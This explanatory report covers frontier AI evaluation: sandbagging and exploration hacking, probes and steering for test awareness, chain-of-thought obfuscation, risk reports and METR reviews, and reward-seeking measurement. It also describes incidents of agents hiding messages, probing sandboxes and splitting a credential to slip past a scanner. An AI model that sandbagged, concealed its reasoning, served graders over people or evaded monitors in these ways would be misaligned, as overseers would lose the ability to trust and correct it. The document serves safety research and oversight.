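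Training also requires correct examples, which may not exist for open-ended research or for an attack that nobody has carried out. On Oak, the effect of training on easier tasks did not carry over to harder ones. A model that hides one dangerous skill is more worrying than one that hides everything.

### How close planted sandbagging is to the real thing

In the game, the red team trained models to sandbag rather than waiting for them to start doing so by themselves. This makes the results too pessimistic in some respects and too optimistic in others.

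Cedar and Oak didn't have to decide when or how to underperform. A model that sandbags unprompted might have to reason about both, and evaluators who can read that reasoning may catch it. Such a model might also have a clearer internal representation of its sandbagging, which would be easier for probes to find. Taylor and colleagues think today's models would probably not sandbag undetectably without special training, though they offer no strong assurance. On this view, the blue team's defeat overstates the present danger from models that sandbag unprompted, and better reflects the danger from a dishonest developer who trains a model to pass.

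The success of training on one example against a simple password lock may overstate how well it would work on a model with goals of its own. Such a model might resist by performing well whenever it recognised training and sandbagging again afterwards.

A model could also resist reinforcement learning, which strengthens whichever of its attempts score well, because training can't strengthen an action the model never tries. *Exploration Hacking*, which the April 2026 highlights summarise, tested this with Qwen3-14B. Versions that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100 training steps, while versions trained to resist did so for more than 500. Some resisted only when there was a sign of evaluation, such as a line of code that loads Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Their pass rate on a programming benchmark fell from 65 to 20 per cent.

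Those models recognised a test and then held back on it, but this was not hard to undo or detect. Ten steps of ordinary training on good examples brought accuracy on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge back from 80 to 98 per cent, and a small AI monitor given only the models' actions could tell them from models that were really weak. None of 12 frontier models resisted training when given minimal information about it. When they could discover more in nearby files, as many as 23.3 per cent of responses contained reasoning about resisting, but the models didn't act on it consistently.

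The evidence shows that models could sandbag during training, but not that frontier models do so today. The best remedy from the auditing game has not yet been tested against a model that is trying to get around it.

### Looking inside with probes

An evaluator who has a model's weights can record what happens inside the model as it runs. The model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer updates and passes on. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and they carry information that may never appear in the model's output.

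A probe is a simple classifier that reads one kind of information from them. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers take these steps:

1. Collect prompts from tests and from real use, and label each one.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations, h, at a chosen layer.
3. Find the weights w and constant b that best separate the two groups using the score w·h + b.
4. Check the probe on new prompts, preferably from sources it was not trained on.

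*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that, in all six models it examined, a probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7. The models' internals evidently carry information about whether a prompt is a test, but a probe with an AUC of 0.7 is far from dependable. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of real prompts will catch only about 18 per cent of test prompts at that AUC.

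A probe may also have learned to detect something other than test recognition. If most test prompts are multiple-choice and few real ones are, the probe can separate the two sets by format, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

The auditing game showed that probes can be hard to rely on even when they are right. The blue team built its deception probe by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or dishonest character and recording the model's activations as it processed true and false statements. The probe's scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the trusted reference model across many tests. The blue team didn't trust this evidence enough to use it, although it was the best available in the first phase.

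The blue team had reasons to doubt its probe results. Baobab's double negatives triggered the probe, and the team saw this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple also looked suspicious, but only because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations. The effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set. The team also told each model to sandbag and checked whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. On Oak the score didn't rise, so the team discarded that probe and avoided an error.

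*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews later work and similarly concludes that probe-based detection varies from model to model and generalises poorly across kinds of deception. The game's rules also favoured probes, because they barred the red team from training its models to defeat them. Earlier research had shown that such training can work. Developers who use a probe's score as a training target may therefore produce a model that evades the probe.

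### Steering, and turning activations into text

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers take the average activations on test prompts, subtract the average on real ones, and get a direction, v, that roughly stands for "this is a test". They then replace h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α should make the model act as if it were in a test, and a negative α as if it were not. If behaviour changes, and equally large changes in random directions don't have the same effect, the model was probably using that information.

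Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well on tests for misaligned behaviour but often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic suppressed the activations linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results were due in part to awareness of being tested. Suppressing the activations is more informative than counting how often a model mentions being tested, because it estimates how much the awareness affected behaviour. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* picks out this case as influential.

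In *Linear control of test awareness reveals differential compliance in reasoning models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered test awareness in several open-weight models and found that it changed their compliance with harmful requests by different amounts and in different directions. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat the experiment on each model. Strong steering can also damage a model's general performance, so odd behaviour may come from that damage rather than from a change in the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

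Probes and steering both require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. In a newer approach, researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and describe their contents in ordinary language, using cases where they already know the right description. Applying it to a test transcript may reveal a suspicion or plan that nobody thought to build a probe for. However, the description can be fluent but wrong. Evaluators can check it against what the tested model does next, or steer that model to see whether the supposed plan affects its actions, but these checks take time.

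Evidence from the auditing game suggests that tools that look inside a model are more useful for directing an investigation than for clearing a model. A probe that gives a correct result for Cedar, no signal for Oak and a wrong result for Baobab can still help evaluators decide which transcripts to read first, or which model to train on the task.

### The chain of thought as evidence

Most evaluators cannot see a model's activations, but many can read at least some of its chain of thought. Test awareness and sandbagging are easiest to find there, because a model that has to work out a plan over many steps often writes it down.

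In the April 2026 sabotage tests, Mythos Preview sometimes continued a sabotage attempt in which the earlier text included reasoning about sabotage. In 65 per cent of those cases, it reasoned about the sabotage but presented the work as harmless in its output, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Someone who saw only the output would have missed this. UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview differs so much from the other two.

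The reasoning can also mislead. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights June 25* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and similar models on harmful behaviour with the chain of thought switched off, then switched it back on. The resulting reasoning sometimes contained open plans to trick the user and sometimes contained innocent-sounding justifications for harmful acts. Some models had learned to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and their reasoning often described the trigger, though nobody had trained them to do this.

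A written plan to deceive is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, but the programming tasks showed that the model may not carry it out. The absence of a written plan is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, usually wrote no reasoning when it cheated in AISI's tests.

How weak it is depends on how the developer trained the model. Google gave the clearest example so far in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to the model's safety, and Google's accompanying report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a mistake in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

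The model learned to stop mentioning shortcuts more than it learned to stop taking them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

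If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable Google run, the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that penalising the reasoning caused the change. This is one comparison on a small run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But a similar effect can be expected elsewhere, because penalising a model for disclosing something trains it not to disclose it. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

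An evaluator who reads a clean chain of thought needs to know whether any part of training put pressure on it, and usually only the developer can say. Evaluators can themselves use the CoTControl benchmark to test how well a model can control its reasoning when it has cause to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

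## From test results to a judgement of risk

Suppose a model solves 12 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and evaluators have checked for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance. They still don't know whether the developer should release it. That judgement also requires premises about what an attacker needs, how fully the test drew out the model's ability, and what barriers stand between the model and a victim. Developers have begun to publish this reasoning in risk reports. Most of it consists of three arguments: the model cannot cause the harm, the safeguards would stop it, or the model would not try.

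### Three arguments for accepting a risk

| Argument | What has to be true | Tests that support it | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do it | The harm requires an ability that the test measures, and the test drew out the model's full ability | Capability tests without safeguards; uplift studies | A high score, a better scaffold, sandbagging |
| The safeguards would stop it | The safeguards cover every route to the model, are switched on, and withstand people trying to get around them | Red-teaming of filters; tests of monitors on planted misbehaviour | A jailbreak that works on most requests, a gap in coverage, theft of the weights |
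| The model would not try | Behaviour in tests carries over to real use | Propensity tests; searches for hidden goals; study of the model's internals | Evaluation awareness; misbehaviour that appears only in rare situations |

In an inability argument, evaluators infer from a model's failure on an easier task that it could not do the harmful one. A failure is stronger evidence when the test is more likely to reveal the ability. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous skill. Suppose also that a model with the skill would pass the test nine times in ten, and a model without it would always fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill drops to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent. If a skilled model would pass only half the time because of poor prompting, a failure lowers the chance only to about 11 per cent.

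Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses this argument for the company's weaker models. In one trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 42 per cent. The second score was 1.7 times the first, below the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic had set. Partly because of this result, Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its lighter set of protections.

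For stronger models, Anthropic argues from its safeguards instead. It accepts that Claude Opus 4.6 knows a great deal about biology, but points to filters that check conversations in real time, bounties for outsiders who break the filters, and staff who vet users exempt from them. Red-teaming can show that such filters are hard to beat, but not that they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are presumably a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the added danger may have been modest. But Anthropic had not yet noticed the gap when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" in February 2026.

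The argument that a model would not try to cause harm does little to rule out misuse, because a human attacker supplies the intent. The argument matters when the concern is that the model will act on its own. The July incident, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), contradicts any broad claim that Claude Mythos 5 would not harm outsiders. A narrower claim could still be true, such as that the model has no dangerous goal it pursues everywhere.

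Developers usually combine the arguments so that if one fails, another still holds. If each of three arguments has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three fail once in a thousand cases. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model is much better at hiding things than its developer believes. Such a model could deliberately underperform on the capability test, evade the monitor and behave well in the alignment tests. The chance that all three arguments fail is then about 5.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from this shared weakness.

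### A template for inability claims

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, provides a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. It uses a format called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that somebody could dispute, and the evidence might be a test result. The argument is the reason the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim above it.

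The template starts from the main claim and breaks it down through risk models, proxy tasks, evaluation settings and results. In an invented example, the main claim is that a model cannot enable an unskilled criminal to break into a company's network.

1. Risk models: the criminal would use the model as an agent that carries out the attack.
2. Proxy tasks: a model that could do this on a defended network could also do it on a simulated network without defenders.
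3. Evaluation settings: testers removed the model's refusals, tried several scaffolds and allowed more tokens than the criminal could afford.
4. Results: in 50 attempts, the model never got beyond the second machine.

A critic can now challenge a specific line. The first is the weakest, because the criminal might instead have the model write messages that trick an employee into giving up a password. Tests of the agent would provide no evidence about that risk. Evaluators cannot test whether a list of risk models is complete, so that claim always depends on specialists having thought of everything important.

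The layout is useful because it makes developers write down links they otherwise leave implicit, but it adds no evidence. The paper offers the template as a proof of concept.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would argue that a model is unable to cause unacceptable harm, because developers already had a fairly established practice of testing for dangerous capabilities. It predicted that this argument would stop working once models crossed the dangerous thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that a capable model will not cause unacceptable harm, and a mistake would have more serious consequences.

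### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic tried out such an argument as practice for obligations that its policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

The report considers nine routes to harm, such as planting backdoors in code, corrupting the training data of future models, and escaping from the company's control. It argues that all nine are less likely for three general reasons. The first two are inability arguments. Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The third is that the model would not try, because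 it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable and hidden work, but less about harms that could follow from a single action, since even an unreliable model can take one harmful action.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive motive would have to work out how to hide it, and that this would show up in its written reasoning. METR replied that training might have taught the model not to mention such motives, in which case there would be no plan to find. A model might also have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them, which would weaken the alignment assessment that Anthropic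 relied on heavily.

METR was similarly unimpressed by trials in which auditors had to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors succeeded, but the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials are poor evidence that auditors would find a subtle one.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models. Even in 2025, though, its judgement relied heavily on Opus 4's capabilities being so limited.

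The review produced some of the most useful results. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR listed six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of the review, and three significant and nine minor issues in the final version.

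### Whether a result carries over

All these arguments extend a result beyond what evaluators tested, often to a related capability. Anthropic's February report considers whether models could automate research in any "key domain", which includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. Anthropic tested AI research, the domain it understands best, and used it as an early proxy for the others. This works if AI research is among the first domains to be automated. That is plausible, since much of the work happens on computers and gives quick feedback, but the tests provide no evidence for it.

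A change of setting can matter as much as a change of task. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but a safety argument based on that result would not have held once they worked in teams.

Modified models raise a different problem, because further training can change a model's behaviour without teaching it much new science. For weapons safeguards, Anthropic gives a modified model the same classification as the model it came from. For sabotage, it did separate alignment assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and of a model for government use, based on Sonnet 4.5.

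New models are harder to cover with tests. The February report lists an Opus 4 uplift result under Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had not repeated the trial. An old result can show at most that a stronger model is no less dangerous. Reusing the result made little practical difference here because both models already had the stronger protections, but it could not have provided reassurance about Opus 4.6.

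METR thought that an expensive new scaffold, such as one that runs the model a thousand times and takes a vote on the answer, might make Opus 4 reliable on software tasks lasting an hour. This contradicted Anthropic's claim about tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR nevertheless treated it as a minor issue, because the scaffold would be costly and impractical, and because a model that could do hour-long tasks would still fall far short of what sabotage requires. This is a good approach in general, since evaluators can rarely show that nothing will change but can estimate how large a change would overturn their conclusion.

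Developers can also state in advance which later models an argument covers. The pilot report did this, and METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within its scope, based partly on unpublished information about how the two models differed.

### Thresholds and safety margins

A threshold is a test result that a developer has said in advance will trigger some action, such as stronger safeguards. Setting it early makes an unwelcome score harder to explain away. Many are rule-out thresholds, meaning that a score below the threshold is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but a score above it does not establish whether the model has it.

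The line should sit below the level that evaluators consider dangerous, because a measured score can understate what people will soon get out of the model. One simple rule is

trigger = dangerous level − elicitation gap − progress before the next test − measurement error

Suppose a score of 80 per cent would be dangerous. Evaluators think attackers could gain 10 points with a better scaffold and expect updates to add 8 points before the next test. The test also has a margin of error of 7 points. The developer should then subtract all three from 80 and act at 55 per cent. This is cautious, since the developer is unlikely to need all three allowances in full, but a developer who waits for a score of 80 is assuming that none will be needed.

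Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning shows why a margin below the limit matters. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, while the control group scored 25 per cent. The ratio was 2.53, below the limit of 2.8, but a score of 70 per cent would have reached the limit and was well within the uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards, and it applied them.

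When a test can no longer rule a capability out, a developer can act as though the model has it, spend time building a harder test, or rely on other evidence and expert opinion. For automated research, Anthropic relied on other evidence.

### The February 2026 argument about automated research

AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or models with harmful goals could end up running the research. Anthropic rated this risk very low because Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate the work. It considered this reason sufficient, so its section on this risk includes no separate defence based on how the model was used or behaved.

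By then the tests were becoming less useful for ruling out risk. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6, which the suite's designer had chosen by judgement. The assessment then depended heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether the model, with better tools, had more than a 50 per cent chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. They said it could not manage ambiguous work lasting a week and lacked the context to set priorities.

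Anthropic's position was defensible. The 0.6 threshold represented parity with an entry-level researcher, while the threat model concerns automating nearly everything that research teams do. A model could pass the threshold and still be far from that level of automation. Anthropic also admitted that this gap was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

In May 2026 METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's size, the framing of its question and its coarse answer options. An employee who saw a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher would have answered no, so 16 seriously worried people could have given the same unanimous no. Even taken at face value, by the bound for unseen events described earlier, 16 noes are compatible with about 17 per cent of similar staff saying yes. Anthropic had also counted one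 missing answer as a no.

The more important objection was that AI research could speed up a great deal before anyone fully automates it. The survey gave some evidence for this, since the median respondent estimated that the model had doubled productivity.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of information that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated to reflect changes that Anthropic planned to make, still found the report's support for this conclusion inadequate.

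The same thing had happened in March, when METR reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident. This is legitimate evidence about a model already in use, but it cannot justify the decision to release the model because it did not exist then. A few weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence about harms that are rare, slow or hidden.

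METR's agreement on automated research covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published before that review, covers a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### The August 2026 report and METR's two reviews

Anthropic's next full report, published on 14 August, covered its models up to 15 July. The company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened after the company found the gap in its filters.

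Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lays out the misalignment argument in eight claims, most of which combine the three basic arguments. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misbehaviour would do little expected harm, and that severe, undiscovered misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. The report is more confident about safeguards against known misalignment, from which catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated", than about safeguards against the undiscovered, pervasive kind, from which harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

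The judgement of risk therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic would have discovered such misalignment. The company offers four reasons to think none exists: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It also lists ways it could be wrong: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, recognise tests more often than it believes, or change suddenly as they grow.

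Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

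These two judgements are compatible, because a misaligned model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe. But that reassurance will not last as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. A "low" rating from such methods is much weaker evidence of safety than the same rating from methods with a record of detecting high risk.

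Unpublished examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might have changed their assessment in either direction.

Anthropic had raised its own risk rating, stated how confident it was in each claim and published its doubts. It had not claimed to have ruled out misalignment. The two organisations agreed on the overall rating but disagreed about how far the alignment evidence supported it. That disagreement matters more for the next model than for this one, especially since it is becoming harder to establish that a model is unable to cause harm, as METR had found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

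The argument about automated research weakened in the same way. Webull reports that Anthropic rated this risk low in August, but with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

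In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic held that they had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. Setting a threshold in advance did not settle the matter because nobody could measure precisely enough whether the models had crossed it.

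### How much to leave to judgement

One response is that expert judgement is unavoidable. Anthropic wrote in February that its staff had no consensus on how likely the automated-research threat was. Every numerical threshold, including the 0.6, also rests on a judgement. A company that followed its thresholds mechanically might halt work because of a badly designed test, or carry on because the test had missed something its staff could plainly see.

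*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange about the drawbacks of this freedom. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had abandoned, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

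The record on automated research gives some support to Calvin's worry. After a model crossed a threshold, the assessment relied heavily on a survey. The next report relied on an estimate of acceleration whose error range extended to both sides of an important value. Anthropic had a defensible reason at each step, yet its assessment never rose above "low". The August report also updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold can be an improvement, and METR had criticised the February argument for overlooking partial automation. Readers could more easily distinguish a correction from a loosening if developers reported the same models' results under both the old and new thresholds.

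*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) accepts that the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods. Cotra, who worked on a METR incident investigation, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. Evaluators would still use judgement, but other scientists could criticise it, reach their own conclusions and assess the evaluators' competence. The obstacle is commercial secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research acceleration, to avoid helping other developers.

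Another remedy requires much less disclosure. In its review of the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. If developers wrote this down before testing, they could still use their judgement but would find it much harder to decide afterwards that a failed test had never mattered.

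## When to evaluate, from training to after release

A safety argument covers a model as evaluators tested it, but the developer keeps training the model, lets staff use it and connects it to new tools. A test result can affect only the steps that come after it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment. The period before deployment is only one of five points at which a test is useful.

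| Stage | What evaluators can test | What the result can still change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier models, small trial runs, the company's security | Whether to start, which data to use, how to protect the weights | Abilities that appear only in the new model |
| During training | Saved copies of the model, and its conduct in the training tasks | Whether to continue, change the training or go back | Effects of later training and tools |
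| Before internal use | The model with the access staff would give it | Who may use it, what it can reach, who watches it | Rare failures, and those that need long tasks |
| Before release | The finished product, with and without safeguards | Whether to release it, to whom and with what protections | Harm during development, and later changes |
| After release | Real use, new tools, incidents | Restrictions, repairs or withdrawal, if the developer hosts the model | Use that the developer cannot see |

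### Why testing at launch came to look too late

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced offensive hacking abilities, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A test just before the announcement could have changed who outside the company got access, but it would have come too late to prevent anything an employee or the model itself did during those weeks.

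Some dangerous models are never released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models broke into other companies' systems in July during internal cybersecurity tests. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it.

In October, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute's own July incident also happened during testing.

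Tests before release still matter for misuse by the public, because most potential attackers get access at release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes how these tests inform release conditions and the design of safeguards. US government testing before release serves a similar purpose.

### Before training

Before training there is no new model to test, so evaluators rely on its predecessors and on forecasts. They can also check whether the company's security would protect the new model's weights. Some measures are much easier to take at this point than later. GovAI's report on safeguards lists filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data as a current practice, and a developer who wants to do this after training has to train the model again.

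In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company said that no incident had prompted the delay.

Developers can also test a small version of a planned training run. In August, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Smaller runs give evaluators a real model to examine before the company commits to the full run, but they can miss behaviours that develop only in a longer one.

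### Checkpoints and reward-seeking

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves partway through training. Evaluators can estimate when a behaviour appeared by testing several checkpoints in sequence. The developer can then look for the cause in that part of training, or return to an earlier checkpoint.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this for reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader rewards, even when its user or developer wants something else. Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because such a model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

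To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and its leadership wants the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the tested model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
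3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate an example. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test. They used two parties with opposing preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only one party's preference attributed it to the others as well.

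They first checked the method on three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version served. They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

In one task, the model could complete the work only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

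| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column applies a measure that Højmark and colleagues use for their coding tests, here calculated from the rounded rates:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

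Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two conditions. The measure is useful because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change, so a strong preference can look weak in percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against leadership, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the models more responsive to graders in particular, not just more obedient to whatever they read.

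The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate even before it read any documents. It became mostly honest only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could do well on a final alignment test because it expects the test to reward good behaviour. Comparing checkpoints can therefore reveal a problem that the final test would miss.

The size of the effect in other models is uncertain, since this was one training run and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either rate alone. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results also don't show how the released version of o3 behaves.

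Evaluators can also watch how a model behaves during its training tasks. OpenAI had a chance to do this before its July incident. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent used a shared software service to leave a note for other agents, although many of these tasks did not allow agents to communicate. By late May, a team had seen such messages and had also seen agents using the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI fixed the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests, but agents rebuilt the message board within days.

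When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that serious unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating had increased as training went on. This evidence had existed while the company could still have stopped the run. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the training or test unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

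OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it already knew about the incident. A monitor would probably do worse at detecting an unfamiliar kind of misconduct.

### Before and during internal use

The next decision is whether to let staff use the model, and with what access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a limited group of staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured.

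In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the task instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. A half-hour test would have made this model look as harmless as the earlier ones.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of steps and can pause the work. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer.

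OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. Rating such an attempt by its outcome may understate the risk. OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion since.

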